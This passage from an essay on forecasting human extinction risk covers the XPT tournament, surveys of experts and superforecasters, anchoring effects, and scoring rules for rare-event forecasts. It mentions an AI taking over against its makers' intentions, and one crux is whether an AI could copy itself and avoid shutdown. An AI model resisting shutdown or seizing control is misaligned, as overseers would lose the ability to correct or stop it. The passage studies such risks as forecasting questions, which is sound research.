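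The critics did not offer their own calculation. One thought the answer should not be much lower than the superforecasters' estimate of a few in a million a year. Another looked for a simple model but found none that seemed satisfactory. They gave good reasons to think that six in a trillion is too low, but those reasons are compatible with both one in a billion and one in a million.

### Setting a floor

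Justifying a floor under an estimate requires evidence that similar arguments fail at a certain rate, and a plausible way for the disaster to happen if the argument for the low estimate fails. Nuclear war meets both conditions. Nobody has tested a model of worldwide famine against a real case, and a war that had already killed billions would leave fewer people to survive whatever came next. Dropping a pencil does not meet the second condition because, as Ord and colleagues point out, we know of no way it could destroy the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

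Some very low estimates need no floor. We can believe that a lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning, even though the organisers might have miscalculated the odds. If they did, the ticket would still be only one of millions, so P(X if not A) is also tiny.

When a mistake could be dangerous, lowering the estimate requires making a mistake less likely. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, testing the method on smaller, more common disasters, and appointing a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. They think such checks could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Independent arguments help most, as with the stars in Bethe's case.

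Grilo had the beginnings of a case for a very small estimate of the risk from nuclear war. A study of nuclear winter projected that, even in the worst case, Australia would produce more food than usual in the second year, so people there might survive while others starved. If researchers using different climate and crop models found the same, that would justify a much lower estimate of the chance that famine kills everyone, but it would take many more such findings to justify an estimate of six in a trillion.

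## What happens when many people are asked

One person's estimate of extinction risk can depend on a single doubtful number. Grilo's, for example, depends on a one-in-a-million chance that a food shortage kills everyone. Researchers also ask groups of people for estimates, hoping that individual errors will cancel out, but they won't if everyone errs in the same direction.

### The Oxford conference

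Sandberg and Bostrom circulated their informal survey at a four-day conference on global catastrophic risk in July 2008. They asked for best guesses about eight kinds of disaster before 2100, and about the overall chance of extinction, but they didn't report how many people answered. These were the median answers:

| Cause | At least a billion deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% |
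| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | 19% |

The median estimates for AI killing a billion people and for AI killing everyone are equal, so respondents apparently saw little chance of an AI disaster that killed billions but left survivors. They thought nuclear war was ten times as likely to kill a billion people as to kill everyone.

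Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers from the medians, although some people may have left a blank because they thought the chance was zero. If so, the medians are too high. They also warn of unpacking bias, the tendency to give an event a higher probability after thinking about the different ways it could happen. Someone who has just considered eight kinds of disaster may settle on a higher total than someone asked only the general question.

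The answers also reflect what worried people in 2008. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI at the top of the list, but when Ord published his table twelve years later, he gave AI 10% and put nanotechnology under "other". Researchers may have had good reasons to worry less about nanotechnology, but we can't tell from a median whether they had learned something or had just turned their attention elsewhere.

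### How the XPT worked

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT to get more careful answers. From June to October 2022, 169 people worked on 59 questions. There were evidently 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though the institute's summaries usually give these numbers the other way round. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, also gives 80 superforecasters but then reports answers from 88.

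The experts qualified through their publications and work history. About half (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The groups differed in more than expertise, since 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both over four stages while working in teams. The institute put experts and superforecasters together and offered prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

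Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such rewards also work poorly for extinction because forecasters wait a very long time to learn whether they were right, and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

The institute therefore used a method called reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. They scored higher the closer their predictions were to what the others actually forecast. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at this also make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the same is true for forecasts about 2100. If everyone made the same mistake about AI, a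 participant could get a perfect score by predicting that mistake.

People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the probability of extinction. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this score, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% among all the experts.

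This is weak evidence for the lower figures. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another's forecasts. They are a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may simply have known one another's opinions.

### What the participants forecast

The XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, so its figures include outcomes in which a few people survive. The last column gives the median estimate from experts on each hazard.

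| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters, by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Experts, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.01% | – |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 0.0018% | – |
| Other natural causes | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 6% |

The institute's funders worried that discussing pathogens might spread dangerous information, so the institute left questions about them out of the tournament and asked them in a survey afterwards. Participants therefore answered these questions without the months of debate.

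The superforecasters' medians for single causes add up to about 0.47% by 2100, less than half their median for extinction from any cause. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the median for each question may come from a different person, and some of the risk may come from causes not on the list.

Forecasters in the XPT also estimated the risk of catastrophes that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause one by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median extinction estimates by their median catastrophe estimates suggests that they expected roughly 18% of AI catastrophes and 2% of nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction.

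For AI experts, the median estimates were 12% for a catastrophe from AI and 3% for extinction, which implies a 25% chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about whether a disaster will happen at all. Their estimates of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity differ by a factor of almost six, but their estimates of the chance that such a disaster would go on to kill nearly everyone else differ by a factor of only about 1.4.

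Ord and the superforecasters disagree on the size of nuclear and natural risks but roughly agree on the ratio between them. Hadshar writes that they also agree on how these risks compare with AI, but Ord's figures make AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' medians make it only five times as dangerous. They disagree even on whether engineered pandemics are more dangerous than nuclear war. Ord puts them at 33 times as dangerous, and the superforecasters at one-seventh. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, which is a wider category than extinction, but that can hardly explain the reversal. Reading the estimates only as a ranking, as Stern suggested, doesn't remove this disagreement.

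Participants disagreed less about how to allocate resources. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. Each side evidently gave the other's judgement little weight, which is surprising if both were weighing evidence carefully. A superforecaster who respects an AI expert should treat the expert's 3% as some evidence that the risk is higher than 0.38%, and the expert should treat the 0.38% as some evidence that it is lower than 3%.

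Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely when they had less reason to fear being proved embarrassingly wrong. They point out that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the distant future.

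However, the moderate short-range forecasts are not good evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2040s will predict a fairly ordinary 2024 and a terrible 2100. The mistake about other people's opinions is better evidence, since the participants had spent months reading those opinions.

The format may also have been at fault. Participants who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* complained about slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous users. One often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the question by then. Another wanted calls in which people could examine one another's assumptions. A superforecaster who was worried about AI thought the discussion was spread over too many questions. They had found no way to get colleagues to look closely at why AI in 2022 was more than hype.

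Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and diseases. This pattern could come from a general belief about how fragile civilisation is or from a gloomy temperament, but not from knowledge of AI. In either case, months of argument about AI would do little to address the source of the disagreement.

Beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world to a similar degree. Superforecasters gave this only a 13% chance, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

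| Median chance of extinction by 2100, among those who answered the later survey | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

When both groups assume that people will build AGI, the ratio between their estimates falls from about nine to six, so most of their disagreement is about what would happen once AGI exists. The comparison is rough, because the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not require AI to be the cause. Superforecasters had already given 1% for extinction from any cause, so on a literal reading, assuming AGI did not change their answer. They probably took the question to be about extinction caused by AI.

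Participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few of them in May 2023, after the more capable GPT-4 came out, and most had not changed their minds. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

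### The spread behind the medians

A median doesn't show how much individual answers differ. In the raw answers the institute published, the highest estimate among the 88 superforecasters of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Six superforecasters answered exactly zero. Some of them may have been rounding down, but if any meant zero literally, no evidence could raise their estimate under Bayes' theorem.

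The answers span eleven orders of magnitude partly because a few are extreme. If we combine the superforecasters and experts, leave out the zeros, and ignore the lowest and highest 5% of answers, the range runs from about one in a million to 37%, which is still a factor of nearly 400,000.

AI experts' estimates for 2100 were closer together. Of the 29 experts, all but two gave answers between about one in 1,000 and near certainty, and the other two gave much lower ones. Estimates from fifteen experts on existential risk in general differed by only one or two orders of magnitude. But their agreement is limited evidence that they are right, because they chose to specialise in existential risk and many had read the same arguments before entering the field.

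People disagreed even more about the near future. AI experts' answers for extinction by 2030 covered some ten orders of magnitude. Among superforecasters, the median was one in a million, but before the team discussions one of them gave 21.9%. The gap between the groups was also wider for earlier dates:

| Extinction from AI | Experts' median ÷ superforecasters' median | Difference in percentage points |
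|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 200 | 0.02 |
| By 2050 | 37 | 1.1 |
| By 2100 | 8 | 2.6 |

The ratio between high and low estimates shrinks for later dates while the difference in percentage points grows, so whether people disagree more about 2030 or 2100 depends on which measure we use. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within a few years and someone who thinks it would need several decades may give similar answers for 2100, but they can't for 2030. In percentage points, nearly all of the disagreement is about later decades.

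The spread also makes the choice of average important. If 5% of the combined group gave at least 37%, those answers alone would make the group's mean at least 1.7%, more than four times the superforecasters' median. Hadshar and the institute concentrate on medians, which hardly change if the highest answers are raised further. This protects the result from a few careless or eccentric participants, but it also discounts the people who gave the highest answers, even if they are the ones who understand the danger.

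The confidence intervals around the medians show only how much each median might change if the institute recruited another group of similar people. One commenter on the institute's announcement found them surprisingly narrow. For extinction from any cause, the upper end was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. Recruiting a thousand more superforecasters would make their interval narrower still, whether or not superforecasters are right about extinction.

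### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who were neither experts nor superforecasters. Their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI, both close to the experts' answers.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

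| | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some retellings give 1 in 30 million as the public's estimate of extinction from any cause, but that figure is for AI alone.

Many people read the result as anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their answer towards it. The examples of very rare events could have drawn estimates down. But asking for percentages may have pushed estimates up, because people mostly use percentages for fairly likely events, and 1% feels like a small number. The institute changed the format and added the examples together, so its experiment can't separate the two effects. Commenters proposed testing them separately, for instance by showing people the lightning example as 0.0003% and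 asking for a percentage, or by asking for "1 in X" after examples of common events.

The lower answer isn't necessarily the more sober one, either. A 1 in 15 million chance by 2100 is about one in a billion a year, some 2,000 times lower than the average extinction rate for mammal species. That average doesn't include the added risk humans face from nuclear weapons. Most of these people probably had no settled opinion about the size of the risk before they saw the question.

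They did give similar answers about proportions. AI accounted for 40% of the total risk in the first survey and 50% in the second, even though the total had fallen by a factor of 750,000. But other polls suggest that even comparisons between hazards depend on the question. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear war would end the human race, and 44% thought the same of AI. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked people that year to choose the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. The two results are compatible, because people can take a danger seriously without ranking it first, but the first poll makes the public seem much more worried about AI than the second does.

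Nobody has repeated the "1 in X" experiment with the XPT's experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the wording had probably affected them less than the public, because most of the experts already had views about extinction and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic agreed, but replied that these reasons didn't show how much less, and that an effect far smaller than a factor of 750,000 could still be large. If the "1 in X" format lowered the AI experts' median even by a factor of 1,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

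The background material for the AI question may also have anchored the experts. It listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, four of which gave exactly 5%, and the AI experts' median of 3% is not far from that. However, the superforecasters saw the same list and gave 0.38%, so either they resisted the anchor or other things affected the answers more. Randomly assigning the next experts to one of the two formats would be an easy way to find out how much the wording matters.

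### Bringing the two sides together

The XPT left open whether people might agree if they concentrated on a single hazard. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, in the project that Karger described, with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

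A concerned group and a sceptical group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small change was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

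Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding. The institute found that they disagreed mainly about how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would still be hard for a very advanced AI, and how well society will respond to the danger.

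Both groups expected AI to outperform people at most economically relevant work by 2100, but they disagreed widely about what would follow. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group with the extinction of large mammals on most continents after people arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of real AI systems behaving dangerously. These starting points are like different choices of reference class, and as with Gott's argument, we can't tell from the evidence which one to choose.

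The institute also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, and mostly chose ones whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if several more years passed without such a finding. For a typical pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

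That is a disappointing result for two months' work, but there is a reason to expect it. The institute gives an example of a fairly informative question. A participant who puts the risk at 25% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average, weighted by probability, has to equal the present estimate:

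(0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) ≈ 25%

If the average came to 15%, the participant would already expect the evidence to justify a lower estimate, and should lower it now. People with coherent views can therefore expect future evidence, on average, to bring them closer to their opponents only if they expect their opponents to change their estimates. The institute notes that two people who knew of a single question likely to resolve most of their disagreement would probably disagree less already.

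Participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers are well informed, but it means the estimates within each group, like the eight that Aird averaged, are not fully independent.

The way participants were recruited limits how far we can generalise from the project. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so its participants had already heard the other side's arguments and rejected them. People with less settled opinions might have moved more. Several sceptics objected to the idea that they were unconcerned. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying warranted the same policies as a 25% chance.

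### Other surveys

Surveys of larger or different groups have produced higher estimates of the risk from AI than the XPT's superforecasters gave. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an equally severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. Other respondents were asked a narrower question, how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

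Failing to control AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the narrower event can't be more likely. But different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Many answers fell close to the boundary between 5% and 10%, so a small difference between the samples might have been enough to move the median from one to the other. Still, it would be unwise to treat "5%" and "10%" in such a survey as precise measurements of what researchers believe. Only about 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that results also varied with the wording in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.

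Forecasters with good records have given very different estimates of the risk from AI. Thirteen members of Samotsvety put the chance of AI taking over against its makers' intentions by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no catastrophe happens before AI that advanced exists. The XPT superforecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by the same date at 2.13%. An AI could take over without killing that many people, so the forecasts don't directly conflict, but the different definitions seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

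People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates than the XPT superforecasters did. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The result covers both outcomes, though it is sometimes quoted as an estimate of extinction alone. Most people in this field were already worried, so the survey can't show what informed people in general believe.

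The institute and the Open Nuclear Network, a non-profit organisation, also asked nuclear experts and another group of superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A nuclear war could kill 10 million people and leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive, so neither figure is an estimate of extinction.

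The superforecasters' 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 million people by 2045 is hard to reconcile with the XPT. Superforecasters in the XPT gave a 1.83% chance to a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. That is about 1.5% by 2045 if the risk is spread evenly over the period. Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the smaller disaster must be at least as likely as the larger one, and it should be a good deal likelier. Yet superforecasters gave it the lower probability. The two estimates came from different people in different years, and some may have changed their view of nuclear war in between. But a group with a firm idea of how the chance of nuclear war falls as the death toll rises would be unlikely to give 1% to one disaster and 1.5% to another 80 times as large.

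## Whether skill at such forecasts can be tested

Two groups of superforecasters gave inconsistent estimates of nuclear risk, and we can't tell from the estimates alone which group to believe. For elections or the weather, we would check whose past forecasts had been more accurate. To do that for extinction, we need a way to score forecasts of very rare events, and a reason to think that people who forecast those events well will also forecast extinction well.

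### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The forecaster scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better.

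The Brier score and the log score are both proper, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. If the chance of rain is 70%, someone who says 70% will average 0.21 on the Brier score, while someone who says 90% will average 0.25. On the log score, the averages are −0.61 and −0.76.

The two rules treat small probabilities very differently.

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
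|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 | −13.8 |

Suppose that one forecaster gives a probability of 1% to each event on a long list, another gives each event a probability of one in a million, and one in 500 of the events happens. The first forecaster's probability is five times too high, and the second's is 2,000 times too low. The first does better on the log score, but the second does better on the Brier score, because that score depends on the difference between the forecast and the actual frequency, which is 0.8 percentage points for the first forecaster and about 0.2 for the second.

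Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give a more extreme case. If an earthquake has a 0.1% chance of happening, a forecaster who calls it impossible gets a better Brier score, on average, than one who gives it a probability above 0.2%. Under the log score, the same forecaster gets minus infinity if the earthquake happens.

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend the log score. They also describe a dispute about whether the scoring rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Some scholars think underestimating these risks is much worse than overestimating them, and want a rule that penalises underestimates more. Karger and colleagues would rather have forecasters state what they believe and let officials allow for the stakes afterwards.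 This seems the better policy, because if a scoring rule rewarded exaggeration, nobody who read a 5% forecast could tell how much of it was belief and how much was caution.

### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, A and B. A puts the probability of extinction by AI at 1%, B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better track record. They argue that A's record is no reason to prefer A's estimate, because A may be slightly better than B at judging everyday events and still overstate tiny risks by a factor of thousands.

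To show how hard it would be to notice that a forecaster overestimates small probabilities, Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% for an event with a one in 10,000 chance. They estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

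We can see where these numbers come from by calling G's floor ε, which here is 0.01. F and G follow different rules only for events with a true probability below ε, and those make up a fraction ε of the total. For these events, F's average advantage is about ε/4 on the log score and ε²/3 on the Brier score. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is therefore

log score: ε × ε/4 = ε²/4 = 0.000025

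Brier score: ε × ε²/3 = ε³/3 ≈ 0.0000003

Luck has a far larger effect on the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). To detect F's advantage, N has to be large enough to make that standard deviation much smaller than the advantage. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many forecasts, so N grows with one over the square of the advantage. The advantage is proportional to ε² on the log score and ε³ on the Brier score, which gives

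log score: N ~ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million

Brier score: N ~ 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion

These rough figures leave out the constants, which would raise the answer for the log score to a billion or two. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could tell from a track record whether a forecaster habitually overstates tiny risks.

### When both answer the same questions

That conclusion depends on F and G predicting different events. Most of the luck in their scores comes from events unrelated to G's floor. For example, a run of surprises on events with a 40% chance could worsen F's score without affecting G's. But if both forecast the same events, they give the same 40%, so the surprises worsen both scores equally, and the scores differ only because of events with a true probability below 1%. Serafini and colleagues compare earthquake models in this way. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference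 between two models' scores on the same events, and express no preference if the data can't separate the models.

The following calculation is original, not one of Narayanan and Kapoor's, though it keeps their other assumptions. F's average advantage on the log score is still ε²/4. The variance of the difference between the two scores is now also about ε²/4, or 0.000025, instead of something like 0.1. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the average advantage must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so

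N ≈ 1.645² × variance ÷ advantage² ≈ 2.7 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 100,000

F and G still give the same answer to 99% of those questions, and those answers don't help to tell the two apart. If the organisers ask only about events with true probabilities below 1%, both the advantage and the variance become ε/4, and about 1,000 questions are enough.

| Questions needed to tell F from G | Log score | Brier score |
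|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 100 million or more | 1 trillion or more |
| Same questions | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true chances below 1% | 1,000 | 800 |

The Brier score's apparent disadvantage disappears when both forecasters answer the same questions. It gives forecaster F a much smaller advantage than the log score does, but it reduces the chance variation in the difference between the two forecasters' scores by an even larger proportion.

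A forecasting tournament could ask a thousand questions, though it would be a lot of work. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of overestimation undetectable, at least for a floor of 1%. Detecting a lower floor takes more questions. If G never gave a probability below one in 10,000, the organisers would need about 100,000 questions about events rarer than that.

We can also test a forecaster without comparing them to anyone else. Suppose someone assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% were right every time, there would be only a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of this, so we should begin to suspect that the forecasts are too high. The same test takes 30,000 events if each forecast is one in 10,000, and three million if each is one in a million. The events have to be unrelated, because 300 questions about the same ceasefire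 may all have the same answer for the same reason.

Earthquake researchers can find enough events to test their forecasts because they divide a region into small squares and forecast the chance of an earthquake in each over five years. For other subjects, Karger and colleagues suggest having forecasters practise on simulated worlds, where they could judge many probabilities below 1%. The organisers could run each simulation thousands of times to learn the true probability.

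### From rare events to extinction

These tests can expose bad habits. If Ed, titotal's overly modest forecaster, gives 5% to every unlikely event, we can detect this with about 60 questions, and we'd then have good reason to ignore his extinction estimate too.

Passing the tests is less informative. A forecaster can do well on earthquakes or plane crashes by finding out how often they happen and adjusting a little, but human extinction has no past frequency to start from. A record of forecasting rare events is more relevant than the election records that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, but it has the same reference-class problem. Karger and colleagues admit that what forecasters learn in simulated worlds might not help them much in the real one, since a century of research has found that people rarely transfer what they learn, even between subjects that differ only superficially.

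An excellent record also doesn't rule out a huge error on a single question. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on 30,000 rare events and overstate the chance of extinction a thousandfold, and the record would look the same as if the extinction estimate were right.

Past disasters at least resemble the events we care about, but *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasters only on disasters that happened discredits even the most skilful forecasters when events are hard to predict. Suppose a deadly pandemic strikes once in fifty years. A careful forecaster gives it a 2% chance every year, and an alarmist gives it 50%. In the year of the pandemic, the alarmist gets a log score of −0.7 and the careful forecaster −3.9. Scores closer to zero are better, so the alarmist looks more skilful, and journalists who interview whoever foresaw the last catastrophe are likely to choose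 the alarmist. Over all fifty years, however, the alarmist totals −35 and the careful forecaster −5.

Even a full record of extinction forecasts would be biased, because people can score forecasts only if humanity survives. Someone who gives extinction zero probability will therefore never receive the infinite penalty that the log score assigns when an event forecast as impossible happens.

### How the XPT forecasts have turned out

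The best available test of the people who made extinction forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, of the 38 XPT questions with known answers, which covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

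Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
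| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we multiply the probabilities in each column, the four results together were about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence in the experts' favor if the results were independent, but faster progress in AI generally would have made all four more likely. The results are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the ratio on any single question is only between two and four.

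The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected slower change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology. Averaging accuracy across the two fields can hide this difference, which matters a great deal for forecasts of extinction by AI. But underestimating the speed of AI progress doesn't show that the superforecasters are wrong about its danger, since most of their disagreement with the experts remained when both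 groups assumed that AGI would exist.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

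The no-change rule predicts that humanity will not die out, and it has been right every year so far. This illustrates how little we can learn about extinction from a short record.

The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk. It could have missed a modest correlation, since it had only 38 questions and several concerned the same technologies. The result still weakens the case for preferring the lower estimates of people with high reciprocal scores, because participants who were good at predicting events did not tend to give lower estimates.

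Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts if they had to choose, because they think past research shows that trained forecasters do better than specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of that research, found surprisingly few studies that compare the two groups. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The review also corrects a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. That claim came from a study of the best method for combining many people's forecasts.

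More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%, so the result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, and the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one if he hasn't.

Karger and colleagues also propose checking whether forecasts change too much, which doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Suppose a coherent forecaster starts at probability p and revises it as news arrives. If we square each change and add up the squares until the answer is known, the total should average p(1 − p) over many questions. For a forecast of 1%, that is 0.0099. Going from 1% to 5% and back adds 0.0032, so someone who regularly does this more than three times per question is overreacting to the news. The check can't show whether 1% was a sensible starting point, though,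 and someone who says one in a million and never revises it will pass.

### Predicting other forecasters

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. In the basic version, organisers divide good forecasters into two teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers might encourage honest work. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give the same answer, nobody gains by changing theirs alone, whichever answer it is. But if Bob and Charlie know that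 Anna always does the work, and that everyone who does the work gets 500 million, they can win only by answering 500 million too.

In this example, an answer of 500 million would win the prize even if it were wrong, as long as careful work led other forecasters to the same mistake. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their mathematical version by assuming that each forecaster's research gives an answer that is right on average. For extinction, that assumption is in dispute. The XPT participants also did months of work without reaching the same answer.

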